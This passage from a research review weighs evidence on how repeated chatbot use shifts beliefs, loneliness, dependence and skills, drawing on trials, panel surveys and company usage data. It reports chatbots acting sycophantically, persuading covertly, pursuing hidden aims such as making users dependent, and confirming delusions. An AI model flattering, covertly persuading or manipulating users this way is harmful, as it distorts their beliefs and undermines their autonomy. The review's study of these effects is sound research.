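| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher | Grew in both groups, faster with the sycophantic chatbot |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points weaker (0.19 SD) | Difference appeared early and persisted |
| Mood after a conversation | Better | Flat or slightly declining |
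| Certainty about one's own view | No significant difference | Flat or slightly declining |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | 0.19 points lower (0.20 SD) | Lower on average over the study |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (−0.03 SD) | No sign of withdrawal |

Of the outcomes measured after every conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot grew. The effect on advice-seeking may partly reflect how much participants liked their chatbot, because the weekly question asked about the one they had been assigned. Someone with a more pleasant chatbot will be more willing to consult it, even if their attitude to AI or to their friends has not changed.

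The result for social satisfaction is more worrying because it concerns participants' relationships with other people. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot did not feel significantly less understood by the people in their lives than those with the neutral one. But they felt more understood by those people than by the chatbot by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their relationships. A statistical analysis supports this explanation, but the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and their social satisfaction.

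Another possibility is that the sycophantic chatbot turned people against whoever they were in conflict with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, the researchers found no increase in blame after one conversation, though twelve might have a different effect.

Both main effects were about as small as the trial could detect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 341 people, and the formula from the loneliness trials gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.21 SD. When a trial has barely enough power, the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have passed the test. The satisfaction result was also exploratory, although the researchers had listed the outcome in advance. The 95% interval around the null result for time spent with others would run from roughly −0.18 to 0.12 SD, which excludes a large withdrawal from other people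 but not a modest one.

### When the cause is repetition itself

Some attitudes change with repeated use whether or not the chatbot is personalised. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, one had access to earlier sessions, and one had information from a survey the user had already completed. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice from session to session. Neither kind of personalisation made closeness grow faster.

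Comparing only the final scores of the three groups would have shown no effect on closeness and missed the rise in all of them. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, and some of the rise might have come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

After the five days, participants in two of the groups also felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. In the group whose chatbot used the survey information, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. The difference between that group and the one without personalisation was statistically significant for experts and not quite significant for friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that has facts about the user seems more like a machine and is a less natural substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation in the trial.

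*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result after longer use, based on another outcome of the four-week ChatGPT trial. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences for discussing personal issues towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. The trial had found no significant effect of topic on loneliness or dependence, so preferences may change before those outcomes do, or without affecting them.

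A single conversation also shifted such preferences. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. This result is hard to compare with the four-week result because the questions and comparison groups differed. Still, a researcher who saw only the four-week result could easily mistake an effect of the first conversation for gradual change over the month.

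### What a trial needs to detect belief drift

A trial of whether chatbot use gradually changes people's beliefs needs to measure those beliefs before use, repeatedly during use, and again after use ends. It also needs to record how much each person used the chatbot and compare repeated use with a single exposure.

The baseline survey has to use the same question as the later surveys, and its timing also matters. In experiments on conspiracy theories, participants explained their evidence for a belief, rated the belief, and then discussed it with an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that explaining a belief can itself make people reconsider it, so the measured change may depend on whether they first rate the belief before or after explaining it. The study included a version with the rating first to test this.

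In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each conversation had exactly ten turns, so everyone had the same amount of exposure. But participants only reported how much their opinions had changed after each conversation, without first rating the opinions themselves, so the study had no baseline. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The dataset leaves out everyone who missed a session, and those people may have found the conversations less convincing. It is useful for studying how people argue with a chatbot, but it can't show how far their opinions drifted.

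A trial needs at least three measurements to show whether growth is speeding up or leveling off. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that such patterns take at least four weeks to emerge. By that standard, the sycophancy trial was slightly too short.

A trial that compares a single exposure with repeated exposure should keep the two as similar as possible in other respects. Velez and colleagues included a single conversation for comparison, but it was also open instead of covert, had about four times as many words on the subject, and came immediately before the final questions. The tenfold difference between the two effects reflects all these differences as well as the number of exposures. It shows that the usual experimental method produces much larger effects than covert remarks in ordinary use, which was the researchers' main question, but it doesn't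 show how one exposure compares with many.

Researchers need a record of what each person received to interpret a null result, as the covert trial shows. Counting persuasive messages may not be enough. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some groups the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Models could learn to detect manipulative tactics, but the tactics they detected did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. A good record would therefore also include how long each argument was, when it occurred and whether the user engaged with it.

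A follow-up survey shows whether a belief has changed or the last conversation was just still fresh in memory. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again five to ten months after one conversation about UK policy and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The remaining effect was small but statistically significant, and a follow-up study of repeated conversations could find a larger one.

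The table applies these requirements to the two longer trials.

| Requirement | Covert persuasion, eight weeks | Sycophancy, three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Several ratings of basic income before treatment | Present for some outcomes, but no matching question for advice-seeking |
| Repeated measurements | Weekly, with one question | Weekly and after every conversation |
| Comparison with one exposure | Included, but open and much longer | A separate study with different outcomes |
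| Record of exposure | Full conversation logs | Twelve assigned conversations, which 84.3% completed |
| Follow-up after use ended | Planned but cancelled | None |

The sycophancy trial has no comparable baseline for advice-seeking. Participants answered questions about "an AI chatbot" in general before the trial, but about their assigned chatbot in the weekly surveys, so the first comparable answers came after they had started using it. The difference between groups could therefore have appeared after one conversation or after several. The comparison between groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned.

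In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 SD) and felt less need to discuss the matter further (0.26 SD). These are plausible early signs of lower satisfaction with other people, but the study did not measure satisfaction itself, so it can't settle this question either.

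Velez and colleagues cancelled their second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the initial effect was so small. This was a reasonable way to save money, but nobody knows whether the open conversation kept its advantage. If that advantage faded as quickly as the effects in *Levers*, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month.

A trial with four groups could test accumulation directly. One group would never hear the argument, one would hear it only in the first week, one only in the eighth week, and one every week. In the simple model above, their opinions would move by 0, 0.3m, m and 4.7m by the end. If repetition added nothing, the last two groups would move by the same amount. If m is 0.05 SD, the model's predicted difference between those two groups is 0.185 SD, and detecting it with 80% power would require about 460 people in each group. That is fewer people than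 Velez and colleagues recruited, but the researchers would have to make sure that the argument actually came up every week. Another survey a month later would measure how much of the change lasted.

### One policy and one style of reply

The researchers deliberately chose basic income as an easy case, and most political subjects would give a chatbot fewer opportunities to persuade users covertly. On the researchers' service, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Opinions on immigration and abortion are probably also harder to change. However, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be restrained. A company could have a larger effect by making its chatbot argue more often, but users would be more likely to notice.

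Even on one policy, basic income, the effect depended on which side the chatbot argued. Covert persuasion moved opponents by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD. In the open conversation, supporters moved more, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD for opponents. The order may have reversed because the chatbot could slip in arguments for the policy more easily than arguments against it.

How much a conversation changes opinions also depends on the model, at least when the model is used to persuade. In a pilot with participants from an online panel, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the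 least.

Models can also influence people without being told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each had one conversation with one of six models, either about a set of policy proposals or about travel. Across 65 proposals, people who discussed the policies tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens hear from experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Those who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects. This influence may well be good for people. A trial that follows a single policy could miss it if views on other policies change more.

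The sycophancy trial used one underlying model and topics chosen to make affirmation risky, so the effects of everyday use may be smaller. Its neutral chatbot was built to avoid validating users, and commercial chatbots may fall somewhere between it and the sycophantic version. The comparison shows the effects affirmation can have, but a company would need to test its own chatbot to learn how much it affects users.

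The results on covert persuasion are least informative about beliefs that users bring to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for an opening and then argue against what the user thought. In the chat logs of delusional users, people raised their beliefs repeatedly and the chatbot agreed with them, so it had many openings and little resistance to overcome. Attitudes can also shift when nobody is trying to change them, as beliefs about AI consciousness did in the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. Neither of the longer trials tested how weeks of agreement affect a false belief that someone already holds.

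## Following people for months, and testing them without the AI

The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks. A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning them a treatment, can run for a year and include very heavy users. But people in a panel study choose how much they use chatbots, and their reasons may also affect how they feel later.

### A year of surveys in four countries

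Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study used four surveys, four months apart, and that 2,149 people answered at least one. Of these people, 50% were in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia.

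In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots over the past four months for social purposes, such as regular social conversations or advice on life decisions. They also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same period, and completed a broader measure of social connection. The surveys also recorded major events such as a move, a breakup or the birth of a child.

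In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots socially, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use four months later. After their use increased, they tended to report more isolation in the following survey. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

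So the panel gives better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. Folk and Dunn called the evidence "consistent" in an earlier version of the abstract but dropped the word from the published version. In both versions, they urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

Many participants also missed surveys. Only 979 people answered all four, and 466 answered three. The remaining third of the sample answered one or two, so their responses can add little to an analysis of change. If people who became very isolated were more likely to stop answering, the panel would underestimate how often that happened.

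### Differences between people and changes within a person

Suppose Ann rates her isolation 5 out of 7 in every survey and uses a chatbot four days a week all year, while Ben always rates his isolation 2 and uses one once a week. Ann's higher use in the first survey predicts that she will be more isolated than Ben in the second. But neither person's isolation or chatbot use has changed, so their answers are no evidence that chatbot use affects how isolated people are.

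A panel can remove this problem by splitting each answer into the person's own average and a departure from it:

isolation of person i in survey t = aᵢ + xᵢₜ

use by person i in survey t = bᵢ + yᵢₜ

Here a and b are the person's usual levels of isolation and use, and x and y are how far the person is above or below them. For Ann and Ben, every x and y is zero. The researcher then estimates how departures in one survey relate to departures in the next:

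xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = p·xᵢₜ + q·yᵢₜ + noise

yᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = r·yᵢₜ + s·xᵢₜ + noise

p and r measure how much an unusual level persists. If q is positive, people who use chatbots more than they usually do tend to be more isolated than usual four months later. If s is positive, unusually high isolation tends to come before unusually high use. Psychologists call this a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It requires at least three surveys because two don't provide enough information to separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

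The personal averages control for anything that stays the same all year, such as a shy temperament or living alone, but not for events. For example, someone might fall out with a close friend shortly before the second survey, start talking to a chatbot at once, and begin to feel isolated only months later, when the friend's circle stops inviting her.

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
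| Days of chatbot use per week | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Isolation (1 to 7) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Her use rises before her isolation does, so her answers raise q, even though the quarrel caused both changes. Someone else might feel isolated right after a quarrel and only try a chatbot months later, which would raise s. A panel with enough people of both kinds would show links in both directions, as the single question about isolation did, even if chatbots and loneliness didn't affect each other at all.

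Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about life events. Hedrih reports that none of the events were associated with a later increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. But the examples don't include a quarrel with a friend or a slowly worsening depression, and it is hard to list everything that could make a person lonely.

The surveys were also four months apart. If heavy use made people lonelier within two weeks and the effect then faded, the changes in use and loneliness would both fall between the same two surveys, and nobody could tell which came first. More frequent surveys would help, though people would probably drop out faster.

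### Why the two measures disagreed

The two measures may cover different things. Someone can feel cut off from other people for a few months while keeping the same friends and family, so a chatbot might affect that feeling without changing the person's wider social life.

Folk and Dunn report that the broader measure was also more stable. If scores hardly move in four months, there is little change to link to chatbot use, and the study may miss a small effect. Scores did fall after breakups, so the measure can detect some changes. But chatbot use would presumably have a much smaller effect than a breakup, so this only makes a large effect less likely.

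It is also possible that the single question produced a false link. One answer on one day contains a lot of random error, while a scale with many questions averages much of it out. As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, adjusting for a noisy starting score can leave use seeming to predict later isolation even if it has no effect. The size of the false link is roughly:

false effect ≈ carry-over × correlation × share of error

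As an invented example, suppose half of any unusual isolation carries over to the next survey, and isolation and use have a correlation of 0.2 within a survey. If random error accounts for 40% of the variation in answers to the single question, the false effect is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 SD. With 10% error, as might be true of a longer scale, it is 0.01 SD. This mechanism would produce the pattern in the panel, where the link appeared with the single question but not with the broader measure.

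Finally, the two results may not really disagree, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be about the same size.

The panel's evidence alone would not convincingly establish a link from use to loneliness, but the link is more credible because the large French randomised trial also found an increase in loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found positive links in both directions. Combining papers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove any bias they share.

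### What dependence questionnaires measure

Loneliness scales have existed for decades, but researchers are still working out how to measure dependence on a chatbot. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots, and compared each study's measures with strict psychological definitions.

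In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is upset by separation. Liking someone's company is not enough to count as attachment. A behavioral addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite real harm, so using a chatbot for reassurance is not by itself an addiction.

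Impram and colleagues concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results are evidence of companionship, and perhaps of comfort in distress, but they are little evidence of whether the students could stop using it.

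This conclusion is about the evidence, and some people may still be addicted. A study that doesn't measure loss of control can't find an addiction or rule one out. The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers lost the records of their original search and had to verify the included studies again. They do not claim to have found every relevant study, and they covered work only up to 2025.

Yan (2026) reached similar conclusions in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, which examined 51 records and found that labels such as reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes. Of the 22 records with original empirical findings, Yan rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so the review is a useful second opinion rather than an independent count of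 the whole field.

Some of the confusion arises because many researchers adapt their questionnaires from existing scales for addiction to smartphones or social media. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) counts at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating intensive use as addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences. Using a work tool every day is ordinary, though the same frequency may be worrying in gambling.

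*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, took questions about craving from a scale of emotional dependence on a partner and replaced the partner with AI. Five experts judged the new questions relevant, giving them an average content validity score of 0.96 out of 1. Their ratings do not establish that adolescents with high scores on these questions would struggle without AI, or that craving a partner and craving a chatbot are the same kind of experience.

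A scale can also combine different kinds of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* used the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which has eight questions about things like excessive trust in a chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT could get the same total as one who constantly checks with it for reassurance, even though the first needs to practise writing and the second may need a different kind of help.

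In earlier validation work, a single underlying factor explained about 58% of the variation in answers to those eight questions, which is good evidence that people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. This consistency doesn't show that the scale measures something harmful, since eight questions about enjoying chocolate would probably get equally consistent answers. The scale also has no clinical cut-off, so researchers can say that one group scored higher than another, but not how many people in each have a problem.

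*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) describes a 15-question attachment scale, developed in five studies with 1,259 people, that distinguishes emotional closeness to the AI from using it in place of human contact. The second is probably more useful for detecting harm, because it concerns the human contact a person has given up.

All these scales rely on people's judgment of themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users may overestimate how useful a model is and misjudge how much they depend on it. This is a hard problem for any questionnaire. Someone who drinks coffee every morning can honestly say that they feel fine and could stop at any time, and only discover the headaches on the first morning without it. To test whether people can do without a chatbot, researchers have to observe them without it.

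### Students who lost their AI help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

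During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group. These percentages are relative to the scores of the group without AI, so the table converts them into marks by assuming this group averaged 40 out of 100 in practice and on the exam.

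| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 40 | 59 | 91 |
| Exam without AI | 40 | 33 | About 40 |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were helping, because the GPT Base students' problem became visible only when they lost access to the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues suggest that these students used it as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without learning how to solve them.

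Because students were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the lower exam scores. But the study compared them with other students, not with their own earlier performance, so it doesn't show that they lost a skill they once had. They may have learned less instead. The GPT Tutor results also complicate the usual warning about AI in schools, since students with the safeguards did far better during practice and apparently no worse in the exam, although they gained nothing lasting.

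### Doctors who worked without AI

A study of experienced professionals can look for the loss of a skill they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. The AI was a program that marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, not a chatbot.

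The centres introduced the program in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A few months of using AI may have made these highly experienced doctors worse at a task that can prevent cancer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, computer scientist Catherine Menon said this was the first study with real-world data that might indicate such a loss of skill in colonoscopies. The loss of skill is uncertain because the study had no group of doctors who continued without AI, and a lot changed between the two periods.

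Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. That gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the researchers did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

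The results for examinations with AI make a change in patients more plausible. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a slightly lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before, though the difference was not statistically significant. They should have done better with AI, which had raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points in 20 earlier randomised trials. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become worse at finding them even with AI.

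Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since unusually high or low results tend to be followed by ones closer to average. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The researchers point out that centres with better results also had more skill to lose, so the pattern fits both explanations. The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall. The 14 men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

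The effect on patients is also uncertain. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These results don't suggest harm, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials need care, because a doctor who has just stopped using AI may not perform like one who never used it. The same problem affects trials of the AI itself. If the unassisted doctors have become worse through using AI on other days, the AI will look more helpful than it is.

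### When a companion changes overnight

Researchers can't easily run an experiment that takes away a chatbot people love, but companies sometimes change or withdraw one. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes, in a *Nature Human Behaviour* study that Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

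The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts about loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

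The suddenness of the changes strengthens this evidence, because users did not choose the timing and are unlikely to have all become unhappy in the same week for some other reason. Users also described more than annoyance at a worse product. They wrote that the chatbot had become someone else, which people do not usually say about redesigned software.

However, the study compares posts, and different people may have been posting after the update. Suppose a forum normally has 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If 40 more people each post a complaint after an update, 53 of the 140 posts will be negative, or 38%, even if the regular members feel no different. Following the same accounts before and after the update would avoid this problem. It would still miss people who never post, and De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average. A word like "depressed" in a post also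 cannot substitute for a clinical assessment.

### Distress at a loss is not the same as harm

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. People also grieve for friends and pets, and few would say that their grief proves the relationship was bad for them. Someone who relies on a wheelchair would also be very distressed to lose it.

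The difficulty is that harm and distress involve different comparisons. Let N be how well a person would be doing if they had never used the chatbot, U how well they are doing while they use it, and R how well they are doing after losing it:

distress at the loss = U − R

harm from using it = N − U

The table shows two imaginary people, with well-being from 0 to 10.

| | Never used it (N) | Using it (U) | After losing it (R) |
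|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Second person | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Both lose three points when the chatbot disappears, so they might write equally desperate posts. But the first person was two points better off with the chatbot, and the second was two points worse off. A study of the update can measure U − R but can't distinguish these two people, because nobody observed N.

The first person is still worse off after the loss than if they had never started. Whether that matters depends on how long it lasts. Two good years may be worth a hard month, but it would be different if the person still couldn't work or see friends a year later. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* similarly distinguishes an understandable response to loss from an inability to adapt that keeps interfering with daily life, though it presents this as a proposal, not an established syndrome.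 A comparison of 30 days on either side of an update is too short to distinguish the two.

The exam results are easier to interpret because Bastani and colleagues had a group that never used AI, so they could compare N with R directly, and because the purpose of practising is to do well without help. The endoscopy study attempts the same comparison but has to use the doctors' earlier performance in place of N, which is why the change in patients matters so much.

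Losing access can also be good for people. In the trial where ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, so R was better than U on that measure. People attached to an AI companion might well have reacted differently.

Trouble quitting is a more direct sign of a problem than distress at an update, because the person wants to stop. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts in which people discussed their own addictive use. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or said it had damaged their work, studies or relationships. One reported chest pain when not chatting. These accounts come much closer to the criteria for addiction than a high score for enjoying a chatbot's company. But because the researchers chose posts about addictive use, the study can show what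 such a problem is like but not how common it is.

Removing a chatbot for research can itself harm participants. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that people who lose a newly formed close relationship at the end of a study may be at risk of grief. In the four-week trial of friendlier chatbots, participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, yet many were already sad to stop by the time of the goodbye test. For people who have had a companion for years, it would be safer to start a panel study and wait for a company to change its product. Researchers would then have each person's answers from before the change, and could compare these people with users of a service that stayed the same over those weeks.

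## Usage data from deployed chatbots

Trials and panel studies include only people who agree to take part. A company that runs a chatbot has records of everyone who uses it, including the very heavy users whom trials rarely reach. These records, called usage data or telemetry, include what people wrote, how often they returned and when they stopped using the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a large study of their own usage data, but only OpenAI followed individual users over time, and it did so for just a few thousand people.

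### OpenAI's study of emotional use

OpenAI published its study in March 2025, along with the results of the 981-person trial it ran with MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes 25 classifiers, each of which has a language model answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 look for narrower signs and run only if a related broad classifier finds something. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

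The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared heavy users, who had each been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users. The heavy users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, some of them more than twice as often.

Counts like these can't show why two groups differ. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, it found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional, and the text chatbot triggered the classifiers for chatbot behavior more often than either voice did. The researchers suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

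The researchers also surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. The two groups answered similarly, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. These small differences may not be representative, because people chose whether to answer. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it may have missed some users of the newer voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

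### What following individuals added

The researchers then linked the conversations of each of about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in less than about 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The total for the whole group could be the same if every heavy user had an emotional conversation now and then.

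Linking also let the researchers look for change over three months. For each user and classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier and fitted a straight line to those shares. They did this only for people who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, about half of the heavy users. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose.

Growing emotional dependence might produce a rising line, but so can chance. Suppose a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, and each has an unchanging 20% chance of triggering a classifier. A line fitted to the user's daily rates will typically rise or fall by about 34 percentage points between the first day and the last, just by chance. With five conversations a day, it will typically move by 15 points. Repeatedly shuffling the order of each user's days would show how many steep lines to expect if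 nobody had changed.

The falling lines are hard to interpret too. People entered the group on a day when they used voice unusually heavily. If they also had more emotional conversations than usual around that time, their rate of emotional conversations would tend to fall afterwards because of regression to the mean.

Even a real rise would not show what caused it, and the researchers say they knew too little about the users to find out.

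### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A privacy system grouped the conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers did not need to read the transcripts.

The researchers define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead to any of these results. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three forms of this potential. The table summarizes the two higher ratings.

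| Form | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Chatbot validates questionable beliefs | Chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | User regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong | User systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot |
| Action distortion | User regularly hands over significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

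A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard, since it counts the model as correct when it rates a conversation severe and the human rates it moderate.

Reality distortion was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

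The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because many people would never tell the chatbot what happened. However, when the harms are this rare, even a small false positive rate could offset many missed cases.

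The study also measured four "amplifying factors": treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. The rates of potential and actual disempowerment mostly rose as each factor became more severe. Part of this link may come from the method, since the same model rated both the factors and disempowerment from the same transcript, and may have given troubling conversations high ratings on everything.

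### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

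User satisfaction is a poor way to detect belief drift, because someone who has come to hold a false belief has no reason to complain. It could also be a poor guide for training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

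Anthropic keeps feedback conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could also look back over a year of them. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They applied the same ratings to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

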